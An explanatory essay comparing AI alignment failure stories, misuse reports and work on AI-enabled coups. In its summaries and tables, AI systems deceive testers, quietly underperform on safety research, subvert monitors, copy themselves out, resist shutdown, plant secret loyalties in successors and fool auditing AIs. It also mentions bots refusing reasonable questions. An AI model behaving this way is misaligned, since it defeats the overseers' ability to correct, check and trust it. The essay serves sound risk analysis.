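# Risks and actors that AI alignment failure stories rarely depicted

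## What are AI alignment failure stories?

An AI alignment failure story is a narrative, offered as a serious picture of a possible future, in which AI that does not do what people intend leads to disaster. Researchers and forum writers have produced such stories since about 2014, mostly as blog posts and sometimes as parts of books. Many appeared on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and AI. *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, the forum's index page for the genre, lists some 45 posts and describes them as a way to make abstract risks more tangible. The stories differ from ordinary science fiction mainly in that their writers think something could really go wrong in roughly the way described, even if the company and its engineers are invented.

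### Alignment, misalignment and takeover

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. This is hard because modern systems are trained rather than written line by line. In training, the system attempts a task, people or other programs score the attempt, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, points out in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) that the people scoring make mistakes. If they believe a false answer, training rewards that answer, along with whatever made the system good at producing convincing falsehoods.

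An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Karnofsky's story begins with trivial cases, in which customer-service bots give wrong product information or refuse reasonable questions. Later, research systems fake data to make their algorithms look better, and trading systems break into other people's bank accounts.

Misalignment does not require hostility either. In *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, a model called Agent-3 flatters its makers and covers up failures wherever training could not check its honesty, but it does not plot against them. Its successor, Agent-4, understands that its aims differ from the company's and plots against it, quietly underperforming on research that might expose it. *AI 2027* therefore calls Agent-4 "adversarially misaligned".

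Specialists also distinguish outer from inner misalignment. In outer misalignment, training rewards a poor substitute for what people want, so even a system that pursues it perfectly does harm, much as a school can raise its exam marks by teaching only the exam. In inner misalignment, the system learns a different goal from the one training rewarded.

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Karnofsky describes AI "defeating" humanity as taking control of the world and doing whatever keeps people out of the way. He leaves open whether that would involve killing them.

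The last term, threat model, comes from computer security and means a step-by-step account of how a particular harm would happen, used to decide what to guard against. A bank's threat model might run from a stolen password to an emptied account, and each step suggests a defence. A failure story is a threat model with added details, such as a company, a country and a month. Each detail makes the story less likely, as Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, acknowledges in *What failure looks like* (2019): "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." Vivid details are not evidence, and a critic who shows that one of them is far-fetched has not yet shown that the underlying mechanism is.

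### Accidents, misuse and structure

Writers on AI risk usually sort it by cause into accidents, misuse and structural harm. In an accident, a system does harm that nobody wanted, as when a car's brakes fail on a hill. In misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm on purpose, as when a driver steers a car into a crowd. Structural harm results from competition and incentives that nobody chose. For example, families buy heavier cars because other families have them, and the roads become more dangerous for everyone even though each purchase makes sense to the buyer. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch credits the term "structural risk" to Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe.

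Misalignment is usually classified as an accident, because nobody at the company wanted it. But accidents can also have structural causes. For example, a company might deploy a system it cannot check because a rival is about to do the same.

Critch argues that structure matters by telling one story three times. In the first version, AI replaces managers before engineers. In the second, it replaces engineers first. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated firms, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. All three versions end in human extinction. Critch concludes that attention should go to the pressure to produce more and faster, and that aligning or shutting down individual systems would not be enough to stop it. He calls such a pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process"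 and gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there no matter who is in front, and anyone who wanders off catches up.

Critch wrote all three endings, so the retelling proves less than it may seem to. It does illustrate what a structural claim is, namely that the outcome stays the same even when the actors' roles change. Critch still thinks alignment matters. He wants AI systems to have strong preferences against human extinction and the firms that use them to face less competitive pressure, and he considers both arguably necessary.

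### Ten stories, 2014 to 2025

The best-known stories, in order of publication, are these.

- *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI that is good at designing AI improves itself until it far outstrips people, then prepares in secret while its makers believe that it is cooperating. Once it is strong enough to win it drops the pretence and strikes, perhaps with weapons that microscopic factories have built all over the world.

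- *What failure looks like* (2019), by Christiano. In the first part AI gets ever better at raising whatever people can measure, such as profits or reported safety, and human judgement slowly loses its hold on where society is going. In the second part, AI systems that seek influence behave well for as long as that pays, until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock sets off a cascade of failures from which people cannot recover.

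- *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (March 2021), by Critch. Companies hand their management to AI software because rivals that do so outpace them, and the automated firms increasingly trade with one another. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives leave no room for human survival nobody can stop them, and they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

- *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), also by Christiano. AI runs factories, finance and defence in ways that people can judge only by results, so they build more and more sensors and audits to catch trouble. Eventually the machines take over the sensors themselves, and every report looks perfect while people are dead or powerless.

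- *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. During an overnight experiment at a fictional technology company, a model that has read about a villainous AI named Clippy infers that it might be Clippy, and copies itself out through a badly built website. Over the following week it steals cryptocurrency, hijacks about a billion devices, sets people against one another online and turns to nanomachines that can devour them.

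- *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), by Karnofsky. Companies train away each bad behaviour that they catch, which teaches their AI systems not to get caught. Warnings accumulate, deployment goes on, and AIs end up running companies and then whole countries.

- *A Friendly Face* (2023), by Karl von Wendt and colleagues at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. A company releases a much-loved personal assistant after its safety team fails to prove that the assistant is deceiving them. Users, managers and officials come to lean on its advice until nobody can act against it, and its real goal remains unknown.

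- *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (February 2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. A company's newest model hides its aims, subverts the systems that should be watching it and spreads copies of itself outside. It then helps to bring about a war between the United States and China and releases engineered pathogens, and a remnant of humanity lives on under its control.

- *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. OpenBrain, a fictional American company racing a Chinese rival, automates its own research until its staff catch Agent-4 planning to make the next model serve Agent-4. In one ending the company presses on and AIs kill everyone; in the other it slows down and humans stay in charge.

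- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A company named Galvanic sets its new model, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems, and Sable uses the time to plan an escape. Copies of it gather money and human helpers and cause a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI, and humanity eventually dies out.

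Some of these authors were replying to others. Christiano opens his 2019 post by rejecting the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise, although he grants that very fast progress would make him expect something closer to it. Critch posted his story on 31 March 2021, which reminded Christiano to publish a similar one he had written some months before. Gwern returned to the sudden takeover and based it on effects that machine-learning researchers already knew about in 2022.

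The stories unfold at very different speeds. In Gwern's story, the AI brings down humanity's networks about a week after it escapes. Christiano's 2021 story centres on a world where about three years pass between the first strangeness and runaway change. He thinks anything from three to thirty years is plausible, and that a much slower version would be significantly less scary because people would have time to fix things.

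Hatred of humans plays almost no part in these stories. Karnofsky supposes that AIs might kill people because they are a nuisance, or by accident, as people have wiped out other species. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs want more space for solar panels and datacentres by mid-2030, so they kill people to clear the land, according to the *Irish Examiner* article *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain discovers in time that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, according to the summary in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up by the AI Futures Project in which three American companies are nearly tied in the AI race.

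### What the authors wanted the stories to do

Authors disagree about whether a failure story is a forecast. Kokotajlo and his co-authors come closest to saying that it is. They name predictive accuracy as their goal, and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They also invited rival scenarios and planned to give out thousands in prizes for the best. They committed to dates so that readers could check years later who was right. At publication, 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In an introduction to the scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues said they hoped it would resemble reality closely enough to help people prepare.

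Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, write in *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to their book, that the Sable scenario "isn't a prediction", and they warn against fixing on one narrative. They tell the story because stories can be compelling in ways that dry reasoning cannot. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they describe Sable's path as one arbitrary route among many to the same endpoint, and rest their case on the arguments in the first part of the book. They suggest that readers who remain unpersuaded write an equally detailed story of their own and see whether it ends well. That is a fair challenge, but it also makes the story very hard to refute, because another route can always replace an implausible step. AI in Context changed the route in its 40-minute video of the scenario. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists plot points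 cut for simplicity and capabilities altered to bring Sable closer to existing systems.

Christiano uses his 2021 story partly as a tool for his own thinking. He calls it the latest in a long series of gradually improving attempts, which a wider community has helped to shape, and he thinks it quite possible that working through the details will change his views on alignment. In the story, alignment is harder than he expects, society copes better, and the outcome is worse. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these, and does not present it as the most likely future.

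Other writers had more modest aims. Karnofsky wanted to help readers visualise the danger and left the arguments to other essays. He set his story in a world much like the present one because he thought the nearest case was the easiest to picture. Gwern wanted to stretch readers' imaginations. Von Wendt's group wanted to raise awareness and said they were not making a prediction. Critch was addressing researchers and institutions. In an earlier essay, he had urged work on interactions between many AI systems and many people but had given no concrete extinction scenarios. He now supplied some, and did not think he needed a solution before doing so.

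These differences affect what a story's omissions imply. A forecaster who leaves something out implies that it will not matter much, but an author illustrating one mechanism does not, although readers may still get that impression.

Critics say that AI alignment failure stories leave out people who misuse AI or seize power with it, governments that act, near misses and partial recoveries, harms short of catastrophe, and whatever the AI itself might experience. Do the stories leave these out? Where they do, did the writers have good reasons? And did researchers and funders, many of whom knew these stories well, spend their time and money on the risks and actors the stories depicted and neglect the ones they left out?

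## Which actors and outcomes do the best-known stories leave out?

A fair test of whether a story leaves something out has to separate what is missing from what has only a small part. *AI 2027*, for example, briefly includes an open model. By early 2026 in the scenario, several rival systems match or exceed OpenBrain's Agent-0, and one of them is an open-weights model, which anybody can download and run. Yet in 2025 Andrew Dickson posted a complaint on LessWrong titled *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI*. He may still be right that open models deserve a bigger part.

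### Six elements and three marks

Five of the six elements below come directly from the critics' list. The other, AI as a character, is listed separately from AI welfare because a writer can describe an AI's plans in detail without considering its welfare.

- Misuse or power grabs: people deliberately use AI that works as they wish, either to do harm or to take illegitimate control of a state or the world.
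- Governments that act: a government or its armed forces decide something about AI, wisely or not.
- Near misses or partial recoveries: a near miss does limited harm but could plausibly have done far more, and failures that people catch and correct count here too. In a partial recovery, people lose something lasting but regain or keep substantial control.
- Lasting failures short of catastrophe: something goes wrong and stays wrong, without mass death or the loss of human control.
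- AI as a character: the narrative follows the aims or reasoning of a particular AI system.
- AI welfare: how well or badly things go for the AI itself, if it has experiences or interests that count morally. Calls for AI rights count, because rights protect interests.

An element "drives the plot" if a main turn of the story would have no cause without it. It is "in passing" if it appears, even as an idea that someone raises and rejects, but no main turn depends on it. Otherwise it is "absent". These ratings cover only the narrative, not an author's commentary before or after it.

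That last condition matters most for *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. Karnofsky states that the hypothetical scenario has ended before turning to an authoritarian government that builds or steals advanced AI, and to digital people whose makers own them as property. If the whole essay counted as the story, misuse would be one of its two main routes to disaster, but under the rule it counts as a detail.

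A plot outline cannot show that a story leaves an element out, so the table covers four of the ten stories. The few elements that plot outlines confirm are present in the other six come later.

| Story | Misuse or power grabs | Governments that act | Near misses or partial recoveries | Lasting failures short of catastrophe | AI as a character | AI welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | absent | in passing | in passing | drives the plot | in passing | absent |
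| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | in passing | drives the plot | drives the plot | in passing | in passing | absent |
| *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* | in passing | in passing | drives the plot | in passing | in passing | in passing |
| *AI 2027* | drives the plot | drives the plot | drives the plot | in passing | drives the plot | in passing |

Across the four stories, the six topics drive the plot in eight of 24 cases, appear only in passing in 13 and are absent in three. Near misses or partial recoveries drive three plots, and governments drive two. Misuse, lasting failures and AI characters drive one each, and AI welfare drives none.

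The critics' claim, taken literally, is therefore mostly wrong about these four stories. A weaker claim, that the neglected elements are present but seldom matter, holds up better. Four of the eight "drives the plot" marks belong to *AI 2027*, which is by far the longest story and has the most room for these elements. In the other three stories, only four of 18 cells have that mark.

### Grounds for the debatable marks

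Misuse is marked "absent" for *What failure looks like* because nobody in it sets out to do harm with AI. Extortion and theft do occur, but Christiano attributes them to corporations that chase profit ever more effectively. The drones in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* are harder to classify. Without good local defences they would descend on cities to steal, kidnap and extort, but their actions are very hard to trace to any legal person, and Christiano does not say whether people sent them. "In passing" seems about right for that story. Karnofsky's story gets the same mark because some customers ask service bots how to do illegal things.

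*AI 2027* is rated "drives the plot" for power grabs, although nobody in it carries one out. In November 2027 of the slowdown ending, a few executives and officials fantasise about taking over the world, and could do it by giving the AIs secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve one small group. Nobody dares to, but fear of a power grab shapes the rules that OpenBrain's overseers adopt. The whole committee must approve changes to the document that governs the AIs' behaviour, and every member can read the logs of every conversation with the models, so that no one can plot with superhuman help. At the end, superintelligence answers to a small group of senior company and government people. A reader who counted only completed power grabs would rate the story "in passing".

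Karnofsky's story only partly leaves out governments. One character suggests lobbying the government to regulate every AI company, and a colleague replies that other countries would then catch up. Nobody in government takes up the idea, though politicians do work with AIs on new laws. *What failure looks like* includes some states that do slow AI down, but it takes only a sentence to describe them doing so and falling behind economically and militarily.

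The "lasting failures" mark for *What failure looks like* depends on where catastrophe begins. Police learn to hide their failures and create a false sense of security, and legislators learn to look as if they are solving problems. These harms make up the first half of Christiano's account and persist for some time while people still have real influence. But he calls the whole process a slow-rolling catastrophe, which, taken literally, includes its early stages. The other three stories have smaller examples. Investors with bad AI advisers permanently lose money in Christiano's later story, an AI-rights party takes over a small country in Karnofsky's, and workers lose their jobs in *AI 2027*.

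Christiano's two stories and Karnofsky's give motives to AI systems as a class. None has an AI protagonist like Agent-4, which enjoys succeeding at tasks and treats most other things as annoying constraints.

AI welfare gets two marks, both on a generous reading. In *AI 2027*, the safety team tests Agent-3 by pretending that an AI rights activist has broken in and wants to free it. In Karnofsky's story, many people suspect that AIs have manipulated or bribed the members of the AI-rights party. A stricter coder would mark both cells absent, because AI rights come up as bait in one story and as a possible tool of manipulation in the other.

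Four of these judgements could easily go the other way: the power grab in *AI 2027*, the lasting failures in *What failure looks like* and the two marks for welfare. Reversing all four would leave five cells marked as absent, 13 as mentioned in passing and six as driving the plot. That would support the critics somewhat more, though most of the elements would still be present.

These marks come from one reader, so small differences between the stories should carry little weight. Researchers who code texts usually have at least two people do it separately, then report how often they agree.

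### Two stories that contradict the critics

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* is the clearest example of a story that does include governments and corrected mistakes. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and regulators eventually shut down the fund. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors who value its output, producing an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because corrupted communications make everything look fine.

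People fix each problem sensibly. They penalise AI systems for fraud discovered later, use corrected figures when an audit proves wrong, and check on the city by satellite. Regulations make drone attacks easier to attribute, and states sign treaties against the worst offences. These fixes work for a long time. But each one adds to the monitoring whose failure ends the story, so the ending would have no cause without the regulators and the corrected mistakes.

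Christiano doubted that real society would be so competent and unified. He described a likely family of alternatives in which AI commits fraud everywhere, people shout at one another, and the systems for correcting problems collapse much earlier. He did not write that version of the story, which would presumably have scored lower on government action and higher on lasting failures.

In *AI 2027*, the American government is involved almost from the start. It adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract, authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese project and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees. After a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo about Agent-4's misalignment, officials join company leaders on an Oversight Committee. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers then question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies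 and shut the model down.

The scenario also includes a "soft nationalization" of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain, the leading company. OpenBrain itself comes under joint management with the government. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to effectively shut down the rivals' advanced AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. In return, the rival chief executives get places in the new leadership.

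*AI 2027* has active governments and a recovery, but the recovery happens only in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to remain in control from the same starting point, and they say it is not a recommendation. A coder who used only the race ending would lower the mark for power grabs to "in passing", because the committee's safeguards against plotting are in the slowdown ending. Misuse would then drive none of the four plots.

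### The other six stories

In four of the remaining stories (Bostrom's, Gwern's, Clymer's, and Yudkowsky and Soares's), the plot centers on a single AI's hidden plan, so all four would score "drives the plot" for AI as a character. Gwern's plot even depends on the model's inference that it might be Clippy. These stories are counterexamples to the claim that failure stories treat AI only as an impersonal force.

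Regulators appear in only one of the three versions of Critch's story. Under the coding rule, they probably count as "in passing", because humanity also dies out in the two versions without them. The plot of *A Friendly Face*, the story of the much-loved assistant, does not clearly determine any of the six marks.

These six probably contain fewer effective governments and fewer recoveries than the four in the table. An AI that prepares in secret and then strikes gives institutions little time to respond, whereas both of Christiano's stories and Karnofsky's are set in a world that has used AI widely for years. The counts above may therefore overstate how often the genre includes effective governments and recoveries.

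Choosing ten well-known stories also affects the result. On LessWrong's index of such stories, readers had given Clymer's 426 points, Gwern's 419 and Critch's 288. The index also lists Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), which is about a power grab and had 57 points, and *What success looks like* (2022), which had 19. Some writers had covered these subjects, but forum readers gave their posts far fewer votes. A list of famous stories can show what most readers encountered, but it is a poor guide to what the whole field had considered. Forum votes also measure fame only among the forum's users.

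### Five scenarios from a survey of risks

For comparison, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, organisational failures and rogue AIs, and illustrates them with five short stories. All three authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, and wrote for a wide audience. They deliberately covered a range of dangers by starting from a list of causes and giving each category at least one story.

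In "Bioterrorism", a company shares a biological design model with approved researchers. The full model leaks within weeks, and an extremist group uses it to make a virus that kills millions. In "Automated Warfare", rival armed forces give AI more and more control of retaliation until one false alarm starts a war. In "Autonomous Economy", people delegate so much that they lose the skills to look after themselves.

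"Weak Safety Culture" follows a chief risk officer whose colleagues overrule every warning. A hacker uses the company's model against a large bank and fails, though he gets further than anyone before him. The other executives take his failure as evidence that their safeguards are good enough. The officer resigns, and terrorists later use a more capable model to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems. In "Treacherous Turn", an AI passes its safety tests by behaving as its testers want, and protects itself from shutdown once people depend on it.

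| Scenario | Misuse or power grabs | Governments that act | Near misses or partial recoveries | Lasting failures short of catastrophe | AI as a character | AI welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism | drives the plot | absent | in passing | drives the plot | absent | absent |
| Automated Warfare | absent | drives the plot | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Autonomous Economy | absent | absent | absent | drives the plot | in passing | in passing |
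| Weak Safety Culture | drives the plot | in passing | drives the plot | drives the plot | absent | absent |
| Treacherous Turn | absent | absent | absent | absent | drives the plot | absent |

The leak in "Bioterrorism" is marked as a lasting failure because nobody can undo it, and recovery is marked "in passing" because someone might eventually contain the virus. Government appears in "Weak Safety Culture" mainly as a victim, but the company hired its risk officer only to comply with regulation. "Autonomous Economy" mentions people whose belief that AIs should have rights makes some systems impossible to switch off.

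Adding the five scenarios to the four stories gives 54 cells, of which 21 are marked "absent", 17 "in passing" and 16 "drives the plot". The share marked absent rises from about an eighth to nearly two fifths, even though Hendrycks and colleagues set out to cover more kinds of risk. Each of their scenarios is a few hundred words long and illustrates one danger, so it leaves out most of the others.

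The result reverses if the overview counts as a single work and gets its highest mark on each element. It then scores "drives the plot" on every element except AI welfare, which scores "in passing". Of the 30 cells across five works, three are "absent", 14 are "in passing" and 13 are "drives the plot". Both ways of counting are defensible, because someone who reads the whole overview learns about all the dangers, while someone who sees only "Treacherous Turn" gets much the same picture as from Bostrom.

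It is also not obvious that the overview belongs in the comparison, since most of it is an essay. LessWrong's index doesn't help decide, because it includes all six instalments of the overview posted on the forum, even the one for discussion and frequently asked questions, and a link to a *Daily Mail* article about Rishi Sunak's plans for policing AI.

People who deliberately do harm with AI drive two of the overview's five scenarios, compared with one of the four stories in the first table. They succeed in both scenarios, but they are extremists, hackers and terrorists rather than governments or companies. The overview and Karnofsky's work both treat the seizure of power by people as a serious danger but leave it out of their stories. Hendrycks and colleagues spend several pages on how governments and companies could use AI to entrench their own power, perhaps permanently, yet none of the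 five scenarios depicts this. Karnofsky introduces his authoritarian government only after his scenario has ended.

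## Where are the people who misuse AI or seize power with it?

People who misuse AI or seize power with it are easier to find in surveys and policy reports than in the famous stories. Samuel Martin collected many such dangers in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (2024), a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Martin asks how people's choices about using transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society, could lead to extinction or something as bad, even if the AI never turns on them.

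### Routes from misuse to catastrophe

Martin began with a 2019 survey that asked researchers how likely various AI catastrophes were. The options were a takeover by a superintelligence, the two halves of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war, misuse and "other". Going by the medians, war, misuse and "other" together received about 40% of the probability, and "other" alone received 20%. The researchers evidently did not think that AI takeover was the only danger, though their median confidence in their numbers was only 2 out of 7.

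Martin sorts the dangers by how they end:

| Route | What happens | Severity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | AI makes wars more likely or more destructive | high | moderate |
| Totalitarianism | one ideology gains permanent control of most or all of humanity | moderate to high | low |
| Decay | AI makes civilisation fragile, without a single decisive war or takeover | low to moderate | high |
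| Non-anthropocentric disasters | the future looks tolerable but loses much of its value, for example because conscious AIs suffer | not rated | not rated |

Short stories illustrate most of these routes. In "The 60 Second War", a struggle over Taiwan and advanced AI ends with drone swarms, bioweapons and new nuclear weapons devastating the planet. In "21st Century Visigoths", weapons of mass destruction come within reach of millions of people, and terrorist attacks become almost continuous. In "Authoritarian Pivotal Act", a company called AlphaBrain secretly builds an aligned superintelligence, fears that a rival will do the same, and takes over the world first. Its world government sets out to prevent an AI takeover and ends up crushing dissent.

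Martin says the ratings are first impressions. War ranks as the biggest threat because it has precedents and because specific technologies could plausibly make it worse. Of these, bioweapons and cyberattacks seem the most pressing, since AI can help with them mainly through software and knowledge, whereas drones and automated command systems must first go through slow military procurement.

In a summary of the report *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024), the Center also counts reckless deployment as misuse, though the word usually implies intent to harm. In Martin's "Heaven on Earth", for example, companies make virtual companions so engaging that addiction breaks society apart, although nobody wanted that to happen.

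Martin also writes that for misuse to become the main worry, AI has to improve gradually enough for human organisations to remain the main actors, and it has to be aligned well enough to do roughly what they want. Most failure stories don't meet the second condition, and the ones in which AI improves fastest don't meet either.

### Misuse in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have described real cases of people misusing their models. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group deceived the company's model, Claude, about the purpose of the work and used it against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed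 a handful of break-ins.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the spying campaign, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally made them up, which slowed the spies down because they had to check the results.

By 2026 more kinds of attacker were working this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One operator, whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used AI at every stage and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

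Criminals worked on a similar scale. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. At another company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Anthropic also found surveillance systems meant to identify and monitor dissidents, which is closer to the worry about political power. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

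Propaganda is harder to measure. In October 2026 OpenAI described two campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. In one, Russian operators used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. The centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the campaign's fabrications spread far enough that fact-checkers and officials rebutted them.

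The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names, and one of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments drew few likes or replies. Across the campaigns, OpenAI found that false stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

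OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that these were the first campaigns OpenAI had reported as high-impact. But OpenAI also said that they closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but that it remains unclear whether such campaigns change public opinion.

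These reports cannot show how common misuse is, because each company sees only its own models and publishes the cases it finds most notable. They also miss anyone who runs an open model privately. The misuse they describe is far less deadly than Martin's scenarios. The culprits are mostly spies, thieves and propagandists, several of whom appear to work for governments, rather than the extremists planning mass death in the stories by Hendrycks and colleagues.

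Whether the damage will grow depends partly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects defenders to have the advantage in cybersecurity. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay published on the blog Windows on Theory in July 2026, he argues that cheap AI labour will make bugs easier to fix and give even a small charity round-the-clock security staff. Anthropic is more pessimistic, because attackers can now rebuild their tools faster than defenders learn to recognise them. The two views are compatible, since Barak grants that attackers may adopt AI sooner. He is less confident about defence against biological weapons.

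### Rulers who no longer need helpers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, leak or strike, which limits what a ruler can do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about what happens if AI can do those jobs instead. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize a country without many people's support. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen even in an established democracy. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

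The argument is about AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. AI systems in April 2025 were far from this capable. By 2030, a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of such an AI if each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain.

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors.

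**AI workforces could be loyal to one leader.** A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. In one of the report's short scenarios, the robots must follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which takes priority. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, so this could happen before anyone plans a coup. It is also hard to specify what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what is legal. A war or pandemic could push untested systems into service.

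**Secret loyalties.** Davidson and colleagues compare a secretly loyal AI to a spy, and worry most about company leaders planting such loyalties. Once AI does the research that employees used to do, few people are left to notice tampering. Each generation of AI also helps to build the next, so a loyalty planted inside a company could eventually reach systems that an army buys. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, although in 2025 such deception was crude and easy to detect.

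A small group could end up with exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, and whoever automates AI research first could gain a large lead over the rest. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult question-answering test. Access could also narrow within a company if executives demand unrestricted use for themselves while AI replaces their researchers. A leader in that position could get help with weapons, hacking or political strategy that nobody else could match.

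The three factors reinforce one another. In the report's most developed scenario, the fictional Nathan Reeves runs an American government AI project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him, and these AIs make all later systems secretly loyal to him. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

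Other routes to power involve hacking an automated army or secretly manufacturing a new one. An elected leader could also seize power without robots, by using superior AI advice to win large majorities, prosecute opponents selectively and remove checks on their power one at a time. Davidson and colleagues compare AI revenue to oil revenue, which can make governments less accountable because they no longer depend on taxing their citizens.

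### The same steps as an AI takeover

*AI 2027* describes Agent-4 planning a successor that would serve Agent-4. Most of the steps could stay the same if the successor served a company head instead. AI would still take over the research, hide an aim from its testers, pass that aim to the next model and spread into the government and the army. Work on detecting hidden aims would therefore help against both an AI takeover and a human seizure of power, and Davidson and colleagues recommend audits to detect such aims.

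Alignment research alone would not be enough, however, because an AI that reliably does what its controller intends is just what a usurper needs. But a human plot, unlike an AI's own, requires a person to ask for forbidden help, obtain the necessary access and keep colleagues from finding out. Rules and suspicious colleagues can obstruct these steps.

### A company head quietly becomes ruler

Alex Kastner turned the argument into a full story, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which the AI Futures Project published in October 2025. Kastner reused the company, models and dates of *AI 2027*, but neither ending of the original leaves a chief executive in sole charge.

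Kastner assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, but that nobody can confidently check what goals an AI has. Kastner also assumes that one company and one country are well ahead of the rest, and that the head of that company wants power enough to take it when he gets the chance.

In July 2027 OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will nationalise his company or regulate it out of business. He wants a good future for humanity and also likes being in control. He has private use of a copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request, and he asks it whether the company's models could be made secretly loyal to him. In August he uses a spy scare as a pretext for relaxing internal checks and tells Agent-3 to go ahead, though he has not yet decided what to do with the result.

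An oversight committee like the one in *AI 2027* forms a few months later. Some of its members consider seizing power, and Agent-4 talks them out of it. Agent-4 then passes its hidden loyalty to Agent-5. In early 2028 the President gives the rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders, who are suspicious, win the right to have their own AIs audit Agent-5, but Agent-5 fools these weaker AIs, and officials attribute the remaining complaints to envy.

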